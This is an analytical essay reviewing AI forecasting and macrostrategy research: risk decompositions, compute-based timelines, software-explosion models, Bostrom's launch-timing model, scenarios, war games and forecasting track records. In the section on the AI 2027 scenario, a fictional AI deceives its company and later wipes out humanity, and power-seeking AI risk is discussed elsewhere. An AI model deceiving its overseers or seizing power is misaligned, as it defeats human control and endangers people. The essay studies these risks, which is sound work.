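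Soares also objected to the method. Critics of long chains of probabilities call the problem the multiple-stage fallacy, and it can arise in several ways. One is that people are reluctant to give probabilities as high as 95%, so they lower their estimate for each step, and the reductions compound. Six steps at 85% each give a combined probability of 38%, but lowering each estimate to 70% reduces it to 12%.

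Another source of error is failing to imagine the earlier steps properly. The probability that AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage is meant to apply to a world in which safe systems have turned out to be much harder to build and companies are eager to use the unsafe ones. A reader who answers with today's world in mind will probably give too low a number. A chain also leaves out all other ways the same outcome could happen. For example, AI systems might take over even if incentives to build them were weak, but the second claim would then be false, so the chain would count the risk as zero.

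Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought it mattered that Carlsmith had listed the steps to a catastrophe rather than the steps to a world where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If lasting safety needs five things to go right, and each has an 80% chance (invented numbers), all five go right only 33% of the time, which leaves a 67% risk. Here the long list raises the estimated risk.

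In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith granted that breaking claims into parts raises real questions, but he didn't think people should stop doing it. A single overall guess can hide how many separate things have to happen. He added an appendix that reworked the argument with fewer premises and stated them in both positive and negative form, while conceding that this didn't account for routes to catastrophe that bypass the premises.

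His reply seems right but incomplete. Someone who gets 5% from the long version and 30% from the short one learns that their opinions are inconsistent, which they couldn't have learned from either version alone. A donor should probably trust the list of claims more than the total.

### Anchoring on computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually known as "biological anchors", tried to forecast when transformative AI would be developed. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then estimated when somebody could afford that much.

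Evolution has already produced one kind of general intelligence, so Cotra used it as a guide to how much computation it might take to train an AI. Carlsmith had estimated that a computer might need around 10^15 operations a second to match a human brain. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, and so has used something like 10^24 operations to learn what they know, which is Cotra's low anchor. Her high anchor, about 10^41, is her estimate of the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. She gave most weight to amounts between these. Her main approach there was to imagine an artificial neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain, and to use trends in machine learning to estimate how much training it would need.

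The anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the calendar date depends heavily on which one is chosen. It also depends on how quickly developers can afford more computation. The affordable amount rises as computation gets cheaper, developers spend more, and better software achieves the same result with less computation.

Suppose a transformative system built with 2020 methods would need a million times more computation than anyone could afford that year, a gap of about 20 doublings. At rates roughly like the ones Cotra used, cheaper hardware supplies 0.4 doublings a year, better software another 0.4, and higher spending 0.5. Together they supply 1.3 doublings a year, which closes the gap in about 15 years.

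Cotra repeated this kind of calculation for every anchor and weighted the results. Her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was around 2050, meaning she thought it was as likely as not to arrive by then. In 2022 she moved the estimate up to about 2040, partly because she had come to picture a less demanding target, in which AI that is very good at programming and research speeds up the rest of the work.

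The assumption about software has turned out to be the least accurate. Cotra expected improvements to halve the computation needed for a given result every two or three years, a gain of roughly 26% to 41% a year. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill work with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they use a figure for language models that works out at about a threefold gain every year. With that rate in the example above, software supplies 1.6 doublings a year, the total rises to about 2.5, and the gap closes in 8 years instead of 15. Ho and Whitfill call the evidence for a steady rate of software progress quite weak, so the threefold figure is rough, but it would have to be very wrong for Cotra's to be right.

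The report's basic assumption, that neural networks would keep getting more capable if developers simply trained bigger ones with more computation, has held up much better. It was still controversial in 2020, but OpenAI has since acted on it on a huge scale. According to Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's annual spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022.

Later events can't easily settle whether brains and evolution were good anchors. A brain and a neural network might use computation so differently that the amount one needs is poor evidence of how much the other needs. The anchors were also so far apart that a very large range of dates would have been compatible with the report.

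### The software feedback loop

Cotra mostly treated software progress as a trend sustained by people. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson examined a loop in which AI systems do the research themselves. Whether progress in this loop speeds up or slows down depends mainly on one number, which they call r.

Software efficiency, A, is how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Cumulative research effort is all the research done on the software so far. The parameter r is the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient, and if r is 0.5, only about 1.4 times.

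In the simplest case, AI does all the research and the stock of chips never grows. Each time A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easier discoveries have already been made, so the next doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last.

When r is exactly 1, that factor is 2. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes as long as the one before. The threshold is r = 1 because doublings get quicker above it, where the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and slower below it, where the difficulty grows faster.

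The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling takes | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.67 | 2.4 months | 3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
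| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24 months | 25 years |

At r = 2.4, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that the formula fits an infinite number of them into about three years. No software can be infinitely efficient, so the formula must eventually fail. Anyone using the model therefore also has to estimate how far software is from its limits, which determines how much it can improve before the acceleration stops. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's paper, estimates this distance.

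Progress can also be dramatic when r is below 1. The follow-up's median estimate is that full automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast as it was in 2020–2024. Suppose that happens and r is 0.8. Progress slows each time software efficiency doubles, but it takes twelve doublings to fall back to the old pace, and by then software is about 4,000 times as efficient. If the old pace was a threefold gain every year, those twelve doublings take about three years, compared with seven and a half at the old pace. Companies and governments might find it hard for quite a while to tell this case from one in which r is above 1.

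#### What is r?

Researchers estimate r from history by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Both are hard to measure. On Forethought's page at Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, a commenter named Serhat complained that the paper's estimate for computer vision runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The table shows that the two ends of that range lead to very different futures. Serhat also objected to using the number of researchers as a measure of research effort, and to extending past trends into conditions that would be nothing like the past.

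Later estimates haven't narrowed the range. The follow-up puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gives about a 60% chance that progress speeds up after the initial jump. At 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, so the loop would end almost immediately.

Ho and Whitfill made new estimates of r, first using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), with wide margins of error in each case. They then measured effort by OpenAI's computing spending and staff, which they took to be growing by factors of 3.7 and 2.3 a year. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because it takes about two-thirds of the research budget. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the weighted growth rate of these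 inputs gives an r of about 0.96, very close to the threshold of 1.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their estimates of r. One is that ideas spill over between fields. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique that owes a lot to work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses part of the effort that produced it. Estimates based only on AI companies also leave out academic work. Ho and Whitfill think that academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than those at the companies. If so, total effort has grown more slowly than effort at the companies, and the true r is higher than estimated.

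#### Do the chips hold everything up?

The most serious objection is that experiments need computing power, and in the simple case above the number of chips stays fixed. So a company might have a million brilliant AI researchers waiting to run experiments.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter with a standard economic formula in which research output depends on both labour and computing, and more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips produce only 1,000^(1/3), or ten, times as much research. This weighting divides the feedback loop's r by three, which puts all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. The estimate from OpenAI's data drops to about 0.32, at which each doubling takes more than four times as long as the last.

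The formula might even overstate the prospect of an explosion. If research can't go beyond a certain point without more chips, extra AI researchers eventually add nothing, and there is no explosion whatever the value of r.

One reply is that better software reduces the computing many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, but much less if ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. Another reply is that AI researchers might choose their experiments better than humans do. The simple model omits this possibility because it includes only the number of AI researchers, not how clever they become. The follow-up paper adjusts the historical evidence for both limited computing and smarter AI, which gives its median of 1.2.

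So the disagreement is largely about the size of two opposing corrections to r. Ho and Whitfill agree that the returns to intelligence might be extremely high, but they point out that the evidence on this is minimal and that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would push r the other way.

Another flaw in the model is that it sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough researchers, software in the model improves almost without limit in an afternoon, even though some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time to run. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version that avoids this problem by making the effect of extra research depend on how good the software already is. This version is more realistic but harder to fit to the data.

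Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and messy historical statistics, and should run experiments. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each discovers. If teams with small budgets do nearly as well, chips are less of a constraint than they seem. They also want to know how much past progress came from better training data, since a large share would make them less confident in the feedback loop. But checking whether a finding holds for the largest models requires enough computing power to train one, which few organisations have. A reader of their essay suggested studying the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as how many examples AI needs to learn a new task.

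A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence, noting that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The warning is fair, and the 60% figure should not be read as though it came from a large sample. The model can still help a funder decide what to investigate. If a cheap experiment showed that chips hold research back much more than the follow-up assumes, the case for preparing for a sudden explosion would be considerably weaker.

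### When to launch superintelligence

Deciding what to do takes more than a probability or a growth rate. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models the decision of how long to wait before launching superintelligence if waiting makes it safer but people keep dying in the meantime. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing.

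The simplest version compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch goes wrong, everybody dies at once. Launching gives people more expected years of life whenever

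(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That figure comes almost entirely from the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the acceptable risk drops to 33%. If life would also be twice as good after the launch, the acceptable risk rises to 67%.

#### How long to wait

Bostrom also includes the launch date, since in practice a launch can be delayed. His main inputs are the annual death rate before the launch (m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%), the annual death rate after it (m₁ = 1/1,400), the risk of disaster from an immediate launch, and the rate at which safety work reduces that risk (s). Each year of waiting lowers the risk, but about 2.5% of people die that year without seeing the benefits.

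Solving his equations for the best date leads to a simple rule. People should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

This level doesn't depend on how dangerous the technology was at the start, which only affects how long it takes to get there. The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%.

| Fall in the risk each year | Launch when the risk is | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
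| 2% | 54% or less | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years |

Bostrom points out that the delays in the last column are longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very fast, there is no need to wait long, and if it hardly improves, there is little point in waiting. At an annual improvement of 2%, launching at once is the best choice in the model even with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because waiting would lose more lives than it saved. Many readers will take that result as a reason to doubt the assumptions.

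He then makes the model more realistic in several ways. If people care less about years in the distant future, the enormous gain in lifespan counts for less and the best launch date usually moves later. The same happens if each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, the date moves earlier. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off also moves the date earlier.

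The most practically interesting refinement is about when to pause. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, safety researchers have to work with weaker ones and guess what will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it in their research. Bostrom expects safety research to progress very quickly in the first weeks or months after that, fairly quickly for about another year, and then more slowly. So for many settings of the model, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full use.

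This result depends on a burst of progress in safety research once the system is finished, which Bostrom assumes because it seems plausible. If that research went no faster than before, there would be less reason to hurry towards the finished system. The result also depends on a developer being able to stop. Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for one of them to pause alone.

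He lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later ones, drive work into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. He says the analysis therefore doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

#### Who counts

Bostrom's model counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. If everyone dies, the model counts the years of life those people lose, but not the lives of the generations that would have followed.

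Critics said this choice determines the answer before the calculation begins. If all that matters is how long the present generation lives, and only AI can extend its life by centuries, then that generation should gamble almost everything on AI. They also argued that living people do care whether humanity continues. A politician who heard that everybody had become infertile, but would otherwise live happily, would call it a catastrophe, yet little would be lost under the model. Critics also objected that Bostrom states some of his claims unconditionally, including the comparison with surgery.

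Bostrom answered that the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, states the assumption. He said governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now, so counting only existing people is the less inaccurate description of their behavior. He also defended the exercise itself, saying that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it, and that his own earlier papers had done so for the view that counts everyone who might ever live. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, which seems a strong point. The paper is still useful, because some people defend fast AI development as a way to save those now alive, and it shows them what their argument requires.

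A rough calculation shows how much the best launch date depends on the aim. Suppose the only aim is that civilisation survives to enjoy its long future. The deaths of individuals during the delay then no longer count, and the only reason to hurry is the chance that some other disaster destroys civilisation first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder along these lines. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, and the annual chance of some other disaster is 0.1% (an invented figure), the best delay is about 21 years, compared with 7 in Bostrom's version, where only living people count. The risk from AI at launch would be below half a percent, compared with 10% in Bostrom's version.

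The longer delay also depends on the annual chance of another disaster, for which nobody has a reliable estimate. If that chance is 1% instead of 0.1%, the best delay falls from 21 years to 11.

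## What do scenarios, exercises and historical comparisons add?

Better arithmetic can't make up for an input that nobody knows how to estimate. Some researchers therefore write out one possible future in detail, ask people to act one out, or look at what happened with earlier technologies, rather than calculate a single number.

### Writing out one future

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American AI company whose systems take over more and more of its research. They began by extending trends, such as the growth of computing power, and wrote the story one period at a time, starting each period where the last ended. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the governments and companies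 involved, and collected comments from more than 100 readers.

In the first ending they wrote, the company finds signs that its best system is deceiving it but keeps racing against China, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. They then wrote a more hopeful ending that branches off at the same point, in which the company slows down and goes back to a system its staff can understand.

The story's two endings diverge at a decision by a handful of people who have worrying but inconclusive evidence and a rival close behind. A probability would average over both endings without showing that decision. With the story, a reader can ask who would have the authority to stop, and what evidence would persuade them. Writing in this detail also exposes inconsistencies, such as assigning the same company chips to research and to serving millions of customers in June.

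National security planners already prepare for scenarios without first agreeing on how likely they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a war over Taiwan. Planners pick scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for.

The usual objection to scenarios is that vivid detail makes an unlikely story feel likely. In a 1983 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people to estimate the probability of a deadly flood somewhere in North America, and another group the probability of an earthquake in California followed by a deadly flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although any such flood would also count as a flood in North America. Similarly, each development added to a scenario lowers the probability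 of the whole story, as each claim did in Carlsmith's argument, yet it may make the story more convincing to readers.

Scenario writers can answer that they don't need this exact story to happen, because many others could lead to the same decision. That is often true, and a reader can check it by removing details one at a time. Removing the Chinese rival, for example, may leave the company facing the same choice. If it doesn't, the rival is an assumption that needs its own evidence. Readers can also make the opposite error. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites older research in which readers rejected predictions that differed from their own, though they readily accept equally strange events once these have happened.

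#### The dispute over the dates

The dates in *AI 2027* drew on a separate model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One version of the model extrapolated the trend in a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR times how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI has a 50% chance of success. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The modellers gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

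In June 2025 a physicist writing under a pseudonym published a long critique. A central complaint was that a curve of this shape reaches infinity on a fixed date, almost regardless of how capable AI is today. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 39 months, twenty take 53 months, and an infinite number take 60. If today's systems were a thousand times less capable, and so needed twenty doublings instead of ten, the forecast date would be only 14 months later. With a steady six-month doubling time, it would be five years later. The critic also thought the curve fitted past data badly.

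Lifland accepted that the model and its presentation contained mistakes, but he defended the general shape of the curve. If AI can eventually do any task a person can, however long, then the measure must become infinite at some date, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. This is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right figure. The team published a new model in December 2025, and Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's own estimate had by then moved from about 2027 to about 2030.

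The critique weakened the scenario's dates much more than the rest of its story. A company could face the decision about a suspicious system in 2030 as easily as in 2027. But anyone who used the scenario to decide how soon to act was relying on its dates, which had the weakest support.

### Acting one out

A single author has to guess what every side would do. In a role-playing exercise, different people make those decisions, and they can surprise each other and the organisers.

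The best-documented exercise about AI is Intelligence Rising. It grew out of an unstructured game that Avin, Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page tried in 2017, and its designers turned it into a structured one at the Future of Humanity Institute two years later. Players form four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams are the governments of the United States and China, and the other two are technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In the 2019 version, a game had between four and eight turns, each covering a year or two. A turn goes roughly like this:

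1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything from a new regulation to an invasion, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret.
3. The facilitator decides what happens, taking all the teams' choices together. Dice and each team's stocks of money, "soft power", "hard power" and "cyber power" help to settle the results.
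4. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, including any harm that AI has started to cause, and the next turn begins.

The limit of two policy actions is meant to make attention scarce. A president who uses both on winning an election has none left for AI. Towards the end, one or more teams may be able to deploy "radically transformative AI", the game's highest level of technology, and roll dice to find out whether it is safe. Afterwards the facilitator reveals the secret actions and the players discuss what surprised them.

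The results can be strange. One early game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and a basic income keeping the population mostly content. China was preparing a small city on Mars. Somebody had reportedly built human-level AI, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

#### What happened in 43 games

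Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, looked back on 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Three facilitators listed what they remembered separately, and a colleague who hadn't run any of the games then helped them to group their answers. They found twelve recurring patterns, including these:

- Teams spied on each other constantly, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was among the commonest events.
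- Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner.
- American companies sided with the United States and Chinese ones with China. The bloc that was behind often attacked to stop the other from deploying its AI.
- Governments made policy slowly, usually in reaction to something that had already gone wrong.
- Cutting off the supply of chips slowed AI down without stopping it, and made the world less stable. In about a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories.

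Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators also came to think that the best results often required an advance agreement guaranteeing each side's independence, whichever side won the race. Without one, the losing side could see its rival's success as a threat to its existence.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait. Perhaps the most striking finding is that no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many of these players knew the subject well and some had spent the game warning others about the danger.

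#### Why the games can't supply probabilities

If the 43 games were independent samples, zero delays would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 7% of games would ever produce one. That estimate would apply only to Intelligence Rising, where bad dice rolls put no lives at risk and players probably want to find out how the game ends after several hours of play.

The rules also partly determine the result. A game with four competing teams and transformative AI at the top of the ladder will tend to produce a race, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it implicitly zero-sum. They also acknowledge that the three facilitators helped design the game, ruled on what the players' actions achieved, compared notes between games and then wrote the paper. The facilitators had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

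The players also weren't a random sample, since they came mainly from groups already interested in AI and about half the games took place in Britain. They tended to play the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, which is better evidence of how such people imagine China than of what China would do.

The games can produce hypotheses, such as that a country falling behind will attack just before its rival deploys, unless it already has a guarantee of independence. A researcher could test this by looking for similar cases in the history of nuclear weapons, or by running two sets of games that differ only in whether the guarantee exists. A difference in the results would still be a fact about players, but it would show that the guarantee matters to people under that kind of pressure. Such conditions mattered in exercises that RAND ran in 2024, where participants'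 recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined human-level AI and how much time they thought they had.

There is also some evidence that role-playing can predict decisions. Avin and colleagues describe research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on real conflicts. Experts and novices both predicted decisions poorly when asked to imagine themselves in the other side's position, but groups who acted out the roles together came much closer to what the real parties had decided. These results are a good reason to prefer an exercise to one expert's guess about how a negotiation will go. They give less support to a game covering a decade of unfamiliar technology, where the players' errors about each turn carry over into the next.

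### Looking for precedents

History has the advantage that the events really happened. The difficulty is deciding which events are comparable.

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often point to electricity, which American factories began to adopt two to four decades before it raised productivity across manufacturing. If AI followed the same course, a system that could do most jobs in 2030 might not transform the economy until the 2050s or later. Sarma and colleagues give reasons the gap might be shorter for AI. Software reaches users over the internet almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help with its own installation.

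The figure for ChatGPT is weak evidence of how quickly companies will reorganise around AI, because signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change. It is more useful to ask why electricity took so long to adopt, and whether AI would remove those causes of delay. New buildings and machinery would still take time, but retraining staff might matter much less if AI did the work itself. Used this way, the comparison provides a list of possible delays to investigate rather than a predicted date.

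It also helps explain why some experts seem to disagree when they don't. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

#### Fitting a curve to the past

A more ambitious use of history is to draw a curve through centuries of data and extend it. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams did this with coal production and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In a more elaborate version, the inventor Ray Kurzweil grants that each technology's progress eventually slows, following an S-curve, but argues that new technologies replace old ones quickly enough to keep overall progress exponential. He expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

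Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. It is hard to tell from early data who is right. If one quantity starts at 1 and doubles at regular intervals, and another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000, they reach 32 and 31 after five intervals. After fifteen, they reach 32,768 and 970. Forecasts based on S-curves can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis used one to estimate that internet use would level off at around 72%, and in the United States it is now about 92%.

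Other researchers have fitted curves to the output of the whole world economy over thousands of years. Growth has sped up enormously over that time, and some of these curves reach infinity within this century. But the figures for early dates such as 5000 BC are reconstructions that rest heavily on rough guesses about population. Suppose three successive doublings of output took 800, 400 and 200 years. If each later doubling also takes half as long as the last, output reaches infinity in another 200 years. If the early figures are wrong, and the first two doublings really took 300 and 245 years while the third still took 200, the same reasoning gives about 900 years.

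#### The charge that the past can't bear this weight

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines what people must assume to predict that AI will transform society. Fisher and Severini, who are political scientists, didn't test the historical data themselves, but they report the systems theorist Graeme Snooks's complaint that the models of Kurzweil and others are insufficient for the conclusions drawn from them. Their own claim is about the burden of proof. They argue that anyone who predicts a transformation must believe that machines can be intelligent and that we could recognise it, that the pattern of history will stay much the same, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. None of these beliefs can be proved scientifically, and researchers who study the very long run have no agreed method for settling their disputes.

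They also suspect that apparently independent evidence rests on the same assumptions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and relied on expert surveys instead. But about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run, and might already have shared the outlook Bostrom was trying to avoid.

This is a strong argument against anyone who calls transformative AI inevitable. It is weaker against the models in the previous section, few of which depend on a law of history. Cotra used the trends of recent decades, and Eth and Davidson ask whether one feedback loop can sustain itself. Such forecasts require progress to continue for some years, but not indefinitely. A sceptic who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity also assumes that the past is a good guide, and has chosen which part of it to use. Fisher and Severini partly accept this.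 They describe sceptics as having subjective beliefs about history too, and they allow that the weaker claim, that a transformation is likely, can be defended.

Economists have found that the productivity of research may be halving about every 13 years, as the easier discoveries run out. Fisher and Severini treat this as a problem for people who expect acceleration. The two sides can read this evidence differently, because it means only that research effort must double every 13 years to keep progress steady. The number of human researchers can't keep doubling at that rate forever. Eth and Davidson use r to address whether the number of AI researchers could.

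Fisher and Severini also worry that the belief could make itself true. If governments and companies think that somebody is bound to build human-level AI, each has a reason to try to be first. Something similar happened with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chip companies came to use it as a timetable, because any company that fell behind would lose business. Scenario writers and forecasters face the same risk, since a detailed story about an AI race may persuade some readers to develop AI faster.

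### Choosing without agreeing on the forecast

The RAND review also discusses what decision-makers should do while these disputes continue. Language models drafted most of its text, and human researchers directed the models and checked and corrected their work. Sarma and colleagues say it isn't a systematic review. Its list of weaknesses in the field is useful but may be incomplete.

The review describes weaknesses that go well beyond any one forecast. Small teams build the influential models, and nobody systematically tries to reproduce or break them. Companies hold the best data on how much AI research AI already does. Economists and computer scientists have no tested way to estimate how quickly the economy will change based on what a system can do. Many forecasts also leave out the decision they are meant to inform. A minister can do very little with a 20% chance of some disaster unless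 somebody also estimates how a particular policy would change it. The review recommends combining forecasts with scenarios to inform such decisions, and paying teams to construct futures in which a leading forecast turns out to be wrong.

Its main practical advice is to separate measures that would help in many futures from those whose value depends on when transformative AI arrives. Having people who can evaluate AI systems would help governments whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, while strict emergency rules make sense mainly if it is coming soon. The table gives invented scores for how well three policies would do in three futures.

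| Policy | Transformative AI by the early 2030s | Transformative AI around 2050 | Capable AI soon, but slow economic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict emergency rules now | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Build up evaluation and monitoring | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Wait and see | 0 | 60 | 70 |

Evaluation and monitoring isn't the best policy in any column, but it scores at most 30 points below the best one, compared with 60 for emergency rules and 90 for waiting. The choice still depends on how likely each future is. If the second and third futures are equally likely, evaluation and monitoring has the highest expected score for anyone who puts the chance of the first between about 17% and 56%. People within that range can disagree a great deal about the future and still choose the same policy. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will transform the world by the early 2030s should prefer the emergency rules.

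The review also matches each kind of policy to the event that should trigger it. Security measures should start when a dangerous capability first exists, even inside a laboratory, because it can do harm before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until the effects on jobs are measurable, provided governments have set up the programmes beforehand. Decision-makers should also name in advance the signs that would make them reconsider, such as AI systems finishing several-week software projects on their own or doing more than half of AI research.

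A common argument for preparing early is that doing too little could be catastrophic, while doing too much only wastes money. Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument, taken far enough, would justify almost any precaution. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from competitors and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted as a result. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the institutions they recommend would not be ready in time.

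## What is the track record of this work?

Advice about preparing for AI is only as good as the judgments behind it, and some of those judgments are now old enough to check. Their accuracy doesn't show how much influence they had, because correct research can go unused and governments can act on research that is wrong.

Evidence about forecasting accuracy is scarcest for the long periods that matter most to this field. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives some of the reasons. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge true or false, and some of the precise ones depend on figures that are secret, unreliable or missing.

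Another problem with forecasts about human-level AI is that very few have come due. Sarma and colleagues count this among the field's main weaknesses. They also describe surveys of AI researchers in which opinion appears unsettled. The median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the estimate for the automation of all human labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Impressive new AI systems may justify part of the change, but estimates that shift this much in a year are hard to plan around. Different wordings of the same question can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

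### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

The best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997. He gave people who followed world politics a list of countries and asked how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether various borders would change or regions break away. The last forecasts could be checked in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

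They scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. On the nuclear questions, specialists in nuclear weapons averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. Someone who knew in advance how common such declarations would be, and gave every country that same probability, would have scored about 0.078.

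*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply by Tetlock's team to three commentators, gives the average 25-year forecasts for each country. These are some of them:

| Country | Declared nuclear power within 25 years? | Experts' forecast | Others' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
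| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

The experts were also better at distinguishing countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers from countries that didn't. In a random pair of 25-year forecasts, one about a country from each group, the experts gave the higher probability to the right country about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the others.

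Expertise didn't help with borders, where specialists averaged 0.097 and everyone else 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups' forecasts also got worse much faster as the period lengthened. One of the commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, suggested that experts have an advantage where causes are fairly regular but not obvious. A country needs a few well-known things to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different reasons. If he is right, macrostrategy researchers probably deserve more trust on the growth of computing power than on how a government will react to an alarming test result.

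The study has serious limits, and Tetlock and his coauthors point out most of them. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The list of successes to predict contained just three countries. The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they concede that any foresight they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They checked how the scores would have changed if Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had all acquired nuclear weapons, and found that the experts would still have done better, though by a smaller margin.

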